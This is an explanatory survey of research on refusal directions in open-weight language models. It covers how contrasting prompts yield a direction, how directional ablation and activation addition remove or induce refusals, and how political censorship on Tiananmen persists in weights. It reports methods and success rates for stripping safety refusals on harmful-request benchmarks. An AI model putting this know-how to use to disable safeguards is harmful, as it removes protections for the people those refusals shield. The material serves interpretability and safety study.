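# Refusal directions in open-weight language models: how steering removes refusals, and what depends on the training corpus

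## What is a refusal, and where in a language model does it arise?

A refusal is a response in which a language model declines to give what the user asked for. Developers train chat assistants to refuse some requests, chiefly those for help with harmful acts, and some developers also train them to avoid political subjects. Anyone who can download a model can examine and alter the computation that leads to a refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* and found that removing a single component from each model's internal activity largely stopped the refusals. Once refusals are removed, a model's answers about a historical subject depend on what it learned before developers trained it to refuse.

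### From a corpus to an assistant

A language model takes in a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers (usually billions of them) that training adjusts. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which it first learns language and facts. The training procedure keeps changing the weights slightly, so that the tokens that really came next become more probable. For a text of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$ it lowers the quantity

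$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

A model learns facts through this procedure without anyone entering them one by one. When a corpus contains many accounts of an event, certain sentences about it become predictable, and the weights come to encode the event along with the grammar of the sentences. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the information in the weights as a lossy and biased compression of the training data.

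At this stage the developer has a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. If its corpus included ordinary histories of the period, a base model given the words "In June 1989 the protests in Tiananmen Square ended when" will probably continue with the Chinese government sending troops against the protesters.

Further training turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers show it requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses and the training rewards the kind they preferred. The part of this training called safety fine-tuning teaches the model, among other things, to refuse certain requests. The usual aim is a "helpful, honest and harmless" assistant, but *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods can serve censors, points out that whoever controls the preference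 data, the choice of raters and the reward can use the same procedure for other ends. For example, a developer who does not want the events of June 1989 in Tiananmen Square discussed can reward responses that avoid them, so that the assistant answers questions about them by describing the size of the square and the buildings around it.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 100 harmful prompts to three versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The base model refused 21% of them, a version with supervised fine-tuning alone refused 99%, and Meta's finished assistant refused 98%. These figures are rough because refusals were counted by phrases such as "I can't" at the start of a response. Still, the base model evidently refuses some harmful requests, and fine-tuning makes refusal nearly certain.

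According to Lin, fine-tuning changes the same weights that encode a model's knowledge and skills, and the corpus already has omissions and slants, so the assistant is not a neutral model with a filter in front of it. *State media control influences large language models* gives an example of a slant from the corpus. Additional pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media made an open-weight model more positive about Chinese political institutions and leaders. Some products do add a separate filter. Lin reports that the official app for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, monitors prompts and responses on a server and interrupts or overwrites those on subjects such as Tiananmen. Lin also finds censorship in the model's weights, so a user of the app cannot tell whether a refusal came from the filter or the model.

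### Four kinds of response

A model can respond to the question about June 1989 with a correct answer, a refusal, a deflection or a false statement. A correct answer states the central fact in a form that readers can check against independent sources. For example, *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) uses the statement that the Chinese government deployed military forces against civilian protesters, which was checked against the BBC, Reuters and academic sources. In a refusal, the model openly declines to answer. In an example from *R1dacted* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 apologises, calls the topic "highly sensitive and politically complex" and suggests asking about something else.

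A deflection gives other material instead of the answer. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reproduces a long response on "1989 Tiananmen Square Highlights" that describes lanterns, dancers and dumpling stalls at the New Year and never mentions the protests. A false statement denies the fact or replaces it with an untrue claim. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities* compares the true sentence with several false ones, including one that describes the gathering as a patriotic celebration that ended peacefully.

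A deflection can contain invented details, such as the exact numbers of lanterns and performers in the response about the New Year, as long as it makes no claim about the protests. A response in the style of official propaganda is a false statement where it contradicts the record and a deflection where it only leaves the events out. The labels describe responses but don't explain why the model gave them. A model may state a falsehood about 1989 because it was trained to do so or because it never learned the truth.

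Counting only refusals would miss much of this. Arditi and colleagues detect refusals by characteristic phrases such as "I'm sorry", a method whose limits they acknowledge, and the response about lanterns contains no such phrase. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* reports refusals, shorter responses and inaccurate responses separately for its 145 political questions. Refusals are also the easiest of the four to recognise. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) had two people label 128 Chinese-language responses from four models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, their agreement was 1.0 for refusals, 0.68 for accuracy, 0.54 for wrong facts and 0.40 for evasion, so figures on deflection deserve less trust than figures on refusal.

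### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Current large language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, between 28 and 40 of them in most of the small models that Frank tested. Every layer reads the running vector for a token, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and they call the list of numbers that the model computes for a token at a given layer an activation. In Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters, an activation in the residual stream has 4,096 numbers. In the notation of Arditi and colleagues, with $x_i^{(l)}$ for the activation of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$,

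$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

Attn stands for attention, the step that brings in information from the token itself and those before it. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. In the question about June 1989, the vector for "1989" initially represents little more than a number. Attention can then add that the question concerns Tiananmen, and later layers can add information stored in the weights about that place in that year.

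Before the model receives a user's question, software wraps it in a chat template, which marks where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. Arditi and colleagues focus on the markers after the question, where the model has processed the whole request but has not yet produced any of its response. The model computes the first token of the response from the residual stream at the last of these markers, so whatever makes "I'm sorry" a likely opening must be present there.

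Frank proposes a rough sequence across the layers in which the model first detects the topic, a learned "routing" then connects the topic with a way of responding, and the output follows. In the experiments, the political topic became recognisable in early layers. Interventions on it changed responses most in the middle layers and less in later ones, which suggests that the kind of response is largely fixed by then. The proposal and experiments come from a single-author preprint on a few small models. Frank describes routing as an abstraction inferred from the effects of interventions, so one should not expect to find a separate module for it.

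### Knowing a fact and stating it

An assistant that answers the question about 1989 with a description of buildings may still have the fact in its weights. To make such a claim precise one has to say what it means for a model to know something, and Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, offer a definition. For a question $q$, form the set $\Omega$ of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible incorrect answer $\tilde a$. Let a scoring function $S$ use the model to rate each answer. The model's knowledge with respect to $S$ is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

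$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big].$$

An external scoring function can use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, while an internal one can also use the model's activations. If an internal function ranks the answers clearly better than every external one, the model has hidden knowledge.

One case in the study concerns the maker of the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. Google's Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" by far the highest probability of the six candidate answers. Two of the six were correct and four incorrect, which gives eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking by probability put the correct answer first in three of those pairs. A linear classifier on the model's activations, trained without the tested facts, did so in all eight. Over about 1,700 questions on spouses,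 authors, record labels and manufacturers, the internal score exceeded the best external score for all three models in the study, by 40% on average, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

Nobody had trained these models to conceal who makes a bus, so a gap between knowing a fact and stating it can arise without censorship. Training a model to avoid a subject can widen the gap, which may also differ between facts about the same event. In *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities*, an 8-billion-parameter model favoured the true sentence about the troops over the false ones by a margin of 17.96, but the margin was −17.56 for the true sentence that discussion of the massacre is censored in mainland China.

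The evidence that the knowledge survives is more direct for censored subjects. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, observe that Alibaba's Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly. The models answered truthfully more often when the experimenters dropped the chat template and let them continue a text, as a base model would. The test favours questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused, so it is less informative about the latter. Frank reports that GLM-Z1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered accurately about Tiananmen in English but refused in Chinese. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), a model that was supposed to be free of censorship explained the protests and the crackdown when it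 ran at 16-bit precision, but refused when its weights were rounded to 8 bits. Rounding is unlikely to have removed the model's knowledge of this one event and left the rest intact.

Du and colleagues looked for where a model stores facts. They ran the model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and on a false one with another city. They then repeated the false run with one activation copied from the true run, and measured how far this moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". A large effect at a position indicates that the model draws on the fact there. The maps of these effects for the base and finished versions of Llama-3.1-8B correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. It is reasonable to infer that the result extends to censored history, but the study tested only simple facts that no developer has reason to suppress.

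A comparison of the base and assistant versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 comes closer to the censored case. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained the base model to reproduce the assistant's activations on harmless text. The activations then also matched on other prompts, except those on subjects sensitive in China, where they still differed sharply. A Llama-2 pair showed no such exception. This is consistent with censorship introduced by the training that turned the base model into an assistant. However, the paper also found that these prompts stood out in a DeepSeek base model, and it warns that such a comparison cannot establish what the developers intended.

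### Concepts as directions

If the same weights hold both the fact and the tendency to avoid it, removing one without the other requires some way to tell them apart. Much of the research relies on the hypothesis that models represent some concepts as directions. A direction is a unit vector $\hat r$ with as many entries as an activation. The product $\hat r \cdot x$ measures how far an activation $x$ extends along that direction, and under this hypothesis a larger value means more of the concept. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work that reports such directions for truth, humour, sentiment and the language of a text. If refusal has one too, an assistant's activations should extend further along it when the assistant is about to refuse the question on 1989 than when it is about to answer a question on the moon landing. Researchers estimate the direction from the difference between average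 activations on two groups of prompts.

Du and colleagues found that the direction separating true from false statements is nearly the same in a base model and its assistant, but the refusal direction changes. Removing the Llama assistant's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 1%, whereas removing the one extracted from the base model left them at 95%. Fine-tuning seems to preserve the model's representation of truth but create much of its refusal behavior.

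However, it is easy to find a direction that means nothing. With 4,096 numbers per activation, Frank could perfectly separate 24 political prompts from 24 neutral ones, but could do the same after shuffling the labels at random. The real labels did better only when the classifier had to sort prompts it had not seen, with 73 to 100% correct across eight models against about 50% for shuffled labels. In a separate test, Frank left a whole topic out of the training, and the classifier still sorted 93.8 to 100% of the prompts correctly at each model's best layer. Even this result shows only that the model represents the subject as political. Researchers can test whether a direction is involved in refusal by changing it and observing what the model does.

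### What open weights permit

The user of a hosted service cannot run such a test, because the service returns only text, sometimes with token probabilities. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Its user can read the activation of any token at any layer and change activations while the model runs, for instance by removing the component along a direction. The user can also change the parameters, by direct edits or further training, and share the altered model. According to Lin, independent groups used both methods to reduce political refusals in DeepSeek-R1, fine-tuning it on factual answers and editing the weights most associated with censorship.

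Running the model on one's own machine also bypasses the server's filters. If the assistant still avoids the question about 1989, the cause is in the weights or the prompt. Lin notes that outsiders cannot distinguish these causes from server filters in closed systems. When the developer has also published the base model, one can ask both versions the same question, which allowed Du and colleagues to compare the models' internals.

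Findings on downloaded weights do not necessarily hold for a service that runs the same model. According to *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, a Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service ran the 8-bit version, the one that refused, while the company had evaluated the 16-bit version during development.

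## How is a refusal direction derived from contrasting prompts?

Researchers derive a refusal direction by running a model on prompts that it refuses and prompts that it answers, recording an activation for each prompt, and subtracting the average for the answered group from the average for the refused group. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations should make refusals more likely, and removing the activations' component along it should make them less likely. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the two groups, because any systematic difference between them affects the vector, even one unrelated to refusal.

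### From one pair of prompts to many

The method grew out of work on changing a model's output without retraining it. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". They called the difference a steering vector and added it to the activations while the model processed another text. The model normally continued the words "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector it produced a declaration of love. In the best case, a vector made from the word "weddings" led GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, to use wedding-related words in over 90% of its continuations, compared with about 2% without the vector.

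Two words differ in more than sentiment, so a vector from a single pair contains a good deal of noise. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair consisted of the same multiple-choice question followed by one of two answer letters, where one letter stood for the behaviour under study and the other for its opposite. With $a(p,c)$ for the activation at answer letter $c$ after question $p$, and $D$ for the set of questions with their two letters, the vector is

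$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in D}\big[a(p,c_+)-a(p,c_-)\big].$$

The two prompts in a pair differ only in the answer letter, so subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's cancels whatever the model represents about the question itself. Refusal was one of seven behaviours in the study. On 50 questions not used to derive the vector, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat gave the refusing option an average probability of 0.78. Adding the vector raised that probability to 0.86, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.56.

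Activations at the letter "A" always differ from those at "B", so if "A" were the refusing option in every question, the vector would contain the difference between the letters as well as refusal. That difference cancels out only if each letter is the refusing option in about half of the questions.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, applied similar methods to honesty, emotion, morality and other concepts. They often started from pairs too, but took the first principal component of the differences (roughly, the direction along which they vary most) instead of their average. They also distinguished reading a concept from controlling it, since a direction that predicts honesty may not affect what the model writes. One of their control operations removes an activation's component along a vector, which later work on refusal calls directional ablation.

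In 2024 Arditi and colleagues combined these methods to study refusal. They took the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, then tested the resulting direction by adding and removing it.

### Difference in means, activation addition and directional ablation

Let $R$ be a set of prompts that the model refuses and $A$ a set that it answers, and let $x(t)$ be the activation for prompt $t$ at a fixed layer and token position. The difference in means is

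$$\mu_R=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t\in R}x(t),\qquad \mu_A=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}x(t),\qquad r=\mu_R-\mu_A.$$

If the two sets are the same size, $r$ equals the average difference in activations between paired prompts, however the prompts are paired. Contrastive activation addition therefore uses the same calculation on closely matched pairs. Dividing $r$ by its length $\lVert r\rVert$, which is the distance between the two averages, gives the unit vector $\hat r = r/\lVert r\rVert$, the refusal direction.

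Activation addition shifts an activation by the whole vector:

$$x' = x + r.$$

Adding $r$ moves the activation of an answered prompt towards the refused average, and subtracting it moves the activation of a refused prompt towards the answered average. Directional ablation removes the component along the direction, however large it is:

$$x' = x-\hat r\,(\hat r\cdot x).$$

Arditi and colleagues apply ablation throughout the residual stream, so that no layer can pass on information along $\hat r$.

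The calculation yields one candidate vector for each combination of layer and template marker after the user's question. Arditi and colleagues test the candidates on separate prompts and choose one that stops refusals when ablated, causes refusals when added, and otherwise changes the model's behaviour little. Their refusal direction is therefore a difference of averages chosen for its effects, and many of the discarded candidates would presumably have failed the test.

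### A calculation in three dimensions

Suppose that activations had three numbers instead of thousands. The model refuses two prompts, with activations (3, 1, 5) and (5, 3, 5), and answers two others, with activations (0, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 1). The refused mean is (4, 2, 5) and the answered mean is (1, 2, 1), which gives

$$r=(4,2,5)-(1,2,1)=(3,0,4),\qquad \lVert r\rVert=\sqrt{3^2+0^2+4^2}=5,\qquad \hat r=(0.6,\,0,\,0.8).$$

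The middle number varies from prompt to prompt, but it averages 2 in both groups, so the middle number of $r$ is 0. It might represent the question's length, its language, or anything else that is the same on average in both groups. Adding $r$ to the answered mean gives (1, 2, 1) + (3, 0, 4) = (4, 2, 5), which is the refused mean.

Now take a new prompt with activation (5, 1, 5). Its component along the direction is 0.6 × 5 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and ablation leaves

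$$(5,1,5)-7\,(0.6,\,0,\,0.8)=(0.8,\,1,\,-0.6).$$

This result's component along $\hat r$ is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, and its middle number is unchanged. The table compares ablation with subtracting the whole vector and lists this component after each activation.

| Starting activation | After subtracting $r$ | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt (5, 1, 5); 7 | (2, 1, 1); 2 | (0.8, 1, −0.6); 0 |
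| Refused mean (4, 2, 5); 6.4 | (1, 2, 1); 1.4 | (0.16, 2, −0.12); 0 |
| Answered mean (1, 2, 1); 1.4 | (−2, 2, −3); −3.6 | (0.16, 2, −0.12); 0 |

Subtraction moves the refused mean to the answered mean, but it also pushes a prompt that the model would have answered anyway down to −3.6, far outside the usual range. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) calls this a major limitation of adding a fixed vector, which does not account for how much of the behaviour is already present. Ablation adjusts to each activation by setting its component along the direction to 0, so the two groups no longer differ on average. However, the average answered prompt has a component of 1.4, and nothing in the derivation guarantees that 0 is a neutral value.

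### Why an average rather than a classifier

One could also train a linear classifier to separate refused from answered prompts and use its direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared this approach with the difference in means on true and false statements. If a model represents truth and an unrelated feature along directions that are not perpendicular, a classifier trained by logistic regression learns a direction tilted away from truth, which reduces interference from the unrelated feature. The tilt helps separate true from false statements but gives a worse estimate of the truth direction. The difference in means does not tilt as long as the unrelated feature has the same average in both groups.

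To test this, they derived directions from statements about which country a city is in and used them to alter how the model processed statements about Spanish vocabulary. They scored the effect so that 0 meant no change and 1 meant that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones. For LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-in-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction scored 0.13, although both classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. By their count, the difference in means had the strongest effect in seven of eight conditions. The study covered only Llama 2 models and simple factual statements, so it supports using the difference in means for refusal only by analogy.

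### What a contrast set must hold constant

Averaging loses its advantage when the groups differ in something other than refusal. Suppose that every refused prompt concerns China and no answered prompt does, and that the middle number of the toy activation grows with how much a prompt has to do with China. The refused mean might then be (4, 14, 5), while the answered mean is still (1, 2, 1). The difference becomes (3, 12, 4), with length 13 and a unit direction of about (0.23, 0.92, 0.31), which mostly reflects whether a prompt concerns China. A question about Chinese cooking that the model readily answers, with activation (1, 14, 1), has a component of 13.5 along this supposed refusal direction. A refused question about another country, with activation (4, 2, 5), has a component of only 4.3. Ablating the direction would still remove part of the refusal signal, but also much of the model's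 information that a question concerns China.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured an effect of this kind on ten concepts unrelated to refusal. The experimenters built steering vectors from examples with a natural mix of topics, and again from an equally large set in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. With the skewed examples, one averaging method's score on a steering benchmark fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and its vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, where 1 would mean that the two directions were identical. Removing the topic component from the vector, using each example's known topic, raised the score to 0.583, which suggests that this component had caused the drop.

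One remedy is to use prompts about China in both groups. *Refusal Steering* does this with 579 politically sensitive prompts about China and 562 general ones. The model's representation of China should then largely cancel out. But one group is political and the other mostly is not, so the vector may contain political content as well as refusal. A question about the 1980 Gwangju uprising in South Korea, which soldiers also suppressed, would match one about Tiananmen in its politics but not in its country. The answered prompts could include both general questions about China and political questions about other countries, so that neither the country nor the politics fully coincides with refusal.

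Arditi and colleagues contrast harmful instructions with harmless ones, not strictly refused instructions with answered ones, so their choice of prompts alone could not separate harmfulness from refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that activations at the end of the instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while those at the template markers after it cluster by whether the model refuses. Steering along the harmfulness and refusal directions had opposite effects in a task designed to tell them apart. Arditi and colleagues read their activations at the markers, so their direction should reflect refusal more than harmfulness.

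Other studies hold more of the request constant. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses only harmful prompts and splits them by whether the unaltered model refused them. Both groups are therefore harmful, though the refused prompts may be more blatantly so. For refusals in general settings, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) describes a set that pairs the same query with a refusing reply and with an affirmative one. The request is then identical in both groups, but the model is reading a finished reply, so the difference between the groups can reflect the wording of refusals as well as the process that leads to one.

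A confound that cannot be removed can sometimes be cancelled by adding statements that reverse it. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, the true ones pair a city with the country most associated with it, so a direction derived from them may represent close association rather than truth. Negated statements reverse this relation. For example, "The city of Paris is not in France" joins two closely associated names but is false. Combining the two sets cancels the association, and it raised the effect score for LLaMA-2-13B from 0.77 to 0.85. However, combining "larger than" with "smaller than" statements lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.26, which Marks and Tegmark found surprising and could not explain.

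Closely matching the topics of the two groups of prompts does not guarantee a useful direction. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) reports that topic matching gave directions that were "geometrically purer but functionally inert", in experiments on a single architecture. One possible reason is that the model represents sensitive prompts that it answers as close to ones it would refuse, so the subtraction removes part of the refusal signal along with the topic.

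### Weighting prompts by how strongly the model refuses

So far every prompt has counted as either refused or answered. A model may, however, refuse the same question in some attempts and answer it in others. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, replace the two labels with a score. They sample the first several tokens of possible responses and let a function $f$ give each opening $s$ a value of 1 for a refusal, −1 for compliance and 0 if it is unclear. The refusal score of a prompt $x$ is

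$$\mathrm{refusal}(x)=\sum_{s}p(s\mid x)\,f(s).$$

If the model's opening is a refusal with probability 0.7, compliance with probability 0.2 and unclear with probability 0.1, the score is 0.5. The score uses several tokens because one is not enough to tell a refusal from compliance. For example, "I'm sorry" and "I'm happy to help" both begin with "I".

Prompts with clearly positive scores form the refused group, and prompts with clearly negative scores form the compliant group. The remaining prompts, with scores near zero, serve as a neutral reference. With $h_x$ for the activation at the last token of prompt $x$ and $\bar h_0$ for the average over the neutral prompts, the refusal vector is a weighted average of distances from the neutral point:

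$$v_{\mathrm{refuse}}=\frac{\sum_{x\in D_{\mathrm{refuse}}}\mathrm{refusal}(x)\,(h_x-\bar h_0)}{\sum_{x\in D_{\mathrm{refuse}}}\mathrm{refusal}(x)}.$$

A prompt that the model always refuses thus counts twice as much as one with a score of 0.5. Cyberey and Evans calculate a compliance vector in the same way, scale both vectors to length 1 and subtract to get $v=\hat v_{\mathrm{refuse}}-\hat v_{\mathrm{comply}}$. If the neutral average in the toy case is (2.5, 2, 3), halfway between the two means, $v$ points along (0.6, 0, 0.8) as before.

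The scaling makes the estimate sensitive to the neutral prompts. Suppose there are only a few and they happen to average (1, 1, 1). Relative to that point, the answered mean is (0, 1, 0) and the refused mean is (3, 1, 4). Scaling and subtracting then gives about (0.59, −0.80, 0.78), whose largest entry in magnitude is the middle one, which has nothing to do with refusal. The method therefore needs enough prompts that the model neither clearly refuses nor clearly answers, and there may be few of these for a model that refuses firmly.

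The neutral point is also a better place to stop than 0. Cyberey and Evans first move an activation to the neutral value along the direction, then push it as far as they want towards refusal or compliance. In the toy case, the neutral average is (2.5, 2, 3), so the neutral value is 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.9, and the first step takes the new prompt from 7 to 3.9 instead of to 0. If this value is neutral, a model left there should be about as likely to refuse as to comply, and at that point their models did refuse harmful instructions about half the time.

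The estimator works with any score that tracks the behaviour. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, but some versions of DeepSeek-R1 often skip it when a question is politically sensitive. The next token either begins the reasoning or ends it immediately, so Cyberey and Evans used the difference between the probabilities of these two outcomes as the score and derived a separate vector for "thought suppression". This score needs no list of phrases, and it correlated better with the model's position along the vector than the refusal score did.

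### Judging answers instead of matching phrases

Cyberey and Evans detect refusals with predefined text patterns. *Refusal Steering* reports that such patterns did not work for the Qwen3 models it studies, which often deflect sensitive questions or give a state-aligned account without using a refusal phrase.

A missed refusal does more harm here than in an ordinary count, because the phrase matcher puts the prompt in the answered group and so changes the vector. Suppose half of the answered group in the toy case were missed refusals, with activations around the refused mean of (4, 2, 5). The answered mean would move from (1, 2, 1) to (2.5, 2, 3), and the difference would shrink from (3, 0, 4) to (1.5, 0, 2), which is half the length in the same direction. If the missed refusals had a different activation pattern from the other refusals, the direction would change too.

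In *Refusal Steering* a second language model therefore acts as judge. The model under study produces several answers to each prompt, and the judge reads each one and gives it a value $z_k$ between −1, for an answer that complies, and 1, for a refusal in the broad sense that includes propaganda and deflection. The refusal score is an average in which more probable answers count for more:

$$c(x)=\frac{\sum_k p_k z_k}{\sum_k p_k}.$$

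Here $p_k$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in answer $k$. Using the probability of the whole answer would give short refusals more weight than long explanations merely because they contain fewer tokens. If five answers are equally probable and the judge labels four as refusals and one as compliant, the score is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. For reasoning models, the judge receives only the final answer.

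This puts evasive responses in the right group, but it also combines refusals, deflections and false statements into a single score. A vector derived from that score is a direction for not giving a straight answer, which might involve different mechanisms. The judge's errors also affect the vector. In Frank's experiment, two human readers agreed far less about evasion than about open refusal, so a judge is probably least reliable on evasive responses, which are the reason for using one.

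### Discounting directions that vary anyway

The ridge estimator in *Refusal Steering* changes the subtraction itself. A large gap between the two averages along some direction says little if answered prompts already differ widely from one another in that direction. Let $\Sigma_A$ be the covariance matrix of the answered group, which records how widely its activations spread in each direction, let $I$ be the identity matrix, and let $\lambda$ be a small positive number. The estimator is

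$$\tilde v=(\Sigma_A+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_R-\mu_A),$$

scaled to length 1. In the toy case, suppose that the three numbers vary independently among answered prompts with variances 1, 1 and 4, and that $\lambda$ is small enough to ignore. The formula divides each entry of (3, 0, 4) by its variance and gives (3, 0, 1), or (0.95, 0, 0.32) at length 1. The plain difference had relied mainly on the third number, where the averages are 4 apart. But the standard deviation of that number among answered prompts is 2, so a gap of 4 is less remarkable there than a gap of 3 in the first number, whose standard deviation is 1.

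The term $\lambda I$ adds a small amount to every variance, which prevents division by zero. An activation can have thousands of entries while the answered group has only hundreds of prompts, so the group has zero variance in some directions. A very large $\lambda$ would outweigh the covariance and give the ordinary difference in means. *Refusal Steering* also combines the ridge correction with weights based on refusal scores. Here the neutral average cancels when one weighted mean is subtracted from the other, so it affects the direction much less than in Cyberey and Evans's formula.

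The correction reduces a confound only if the confounding property varies within the answered group. If only some answered prompts concern China, the group's activations vary widely along the direction for that topic, and dividing by this large variance shrinks the confound. If none do, the variance is small and dividing by it enlarges the confound, so a more elaborate estimator does not make up for a badly chosen contrast set.

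There is also reason to doubt that the ridge direction is the best one to steer along. Marks and Tegmark use a similar correction, with the covariance of both groups, to classify statements, but keep the uncorrected difference as their estimate of the truth direction. They prove that logistic regression would find the corrected vector under idealised conditions, and in their experiments logistic regression usually affected the model's answers less than the uncorrected difference did. *Refusal Steering* compares the estimators on one 80-billion-parameter model and reports mixed results. The ridge estimator removed more political refusals than the plain difference when both groups concerned China, but fewer after the experimenters enlarged the set and added mathematics, code and everyday conversation to the answered group. On the larger set, the weighted ridge version removed the most.

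## Does a single direction control refusal?

In chat models from 2023 and early 2024, changing one well-chosen direction was usually enough to stop refusals or to cause them. Later experiments found several directions with similar effects, and showed that in reasoning models, the text the model writes before its answer also influences refusal. These findings conflict only if "control" means that a direction is the only internal cause of refusal.

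### The experiments of 2024

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they derived candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then used another 32 of each to choose one direction.

They then ran two tests on new instructions. In the first, they removed the direction from every activation while the models responded to 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test collection. The unaltered models refused nearly all of these, and the altered ones refused far fewer. They measured refusals by counting refusal phrases, but this count cannot distinguish an answer from gibberish, so they also used another model, Meta's Llama Guard 2, to judge whether each response was unsafe. In the second test, they added the vector while the models responded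 to 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide this information because yoga might be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. It is necessary if removing it stops refusals, and sufficient if adding it makes the model refuse even a harmless request, such as a question about yoga. Neither test is enough alone. For example, removing a direction might stop refusals merely by disrupting the model, but then adding it should not produce a well-formed refusal of a harmless question.

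Both tests alter activations artificially, but the study also includes a case in which only the input changed. Certain meaningless-looking strings stop a model from refusing when they follow a request. The experimenters tested one on Qwen 1.8B with 128 harmful requests. The activations extended far along the refusal direction whether the requests appeared alone or with a random string after them. With the effective string, they extended about as far as they did for harmless instructions. The direction therefore tracks refusal even when nobody edits the activations, at least for this one model and string.

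The claim that the direction is necessary for refusal holds less well for Llama 2 when there is a system prompt, which is text before the conversation that gives the assistant general instructions. In a separate test with 159 requests from HarmBench, another public collection, Arditi and colleagues edited the weights so that the model could no longer write to the direction, which is equivalent to ablating it. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the edit bypassed refusal, as measured by HarmBench's classifier.

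| Model | With system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's is minimal. Further analysis suggested that this difference did not fully explain the gap, and that the two families may respond differently to system prompts in general. Either way, Llama 2 could apparently refuse without relying on the refusal direction.

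Arditi and colleagues describe their study as an existence proof and warn that its findings may not generalise to larger or later models. They also leave open what the direction represents, which could be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* examines what the refusal direction represents in three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Without the chat template markers, Llama 3 refused 58.9% of harmful instructions instead of 96%, and Llama 2 and Qwen2 also refused fewer. The models evidently form part of the refusal at these markers.

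The experimenters therefore derived a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the markers. On Llama 2, these directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. For comparison, the activations of refused instructions had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of accepted instructions had an average of −0.14.

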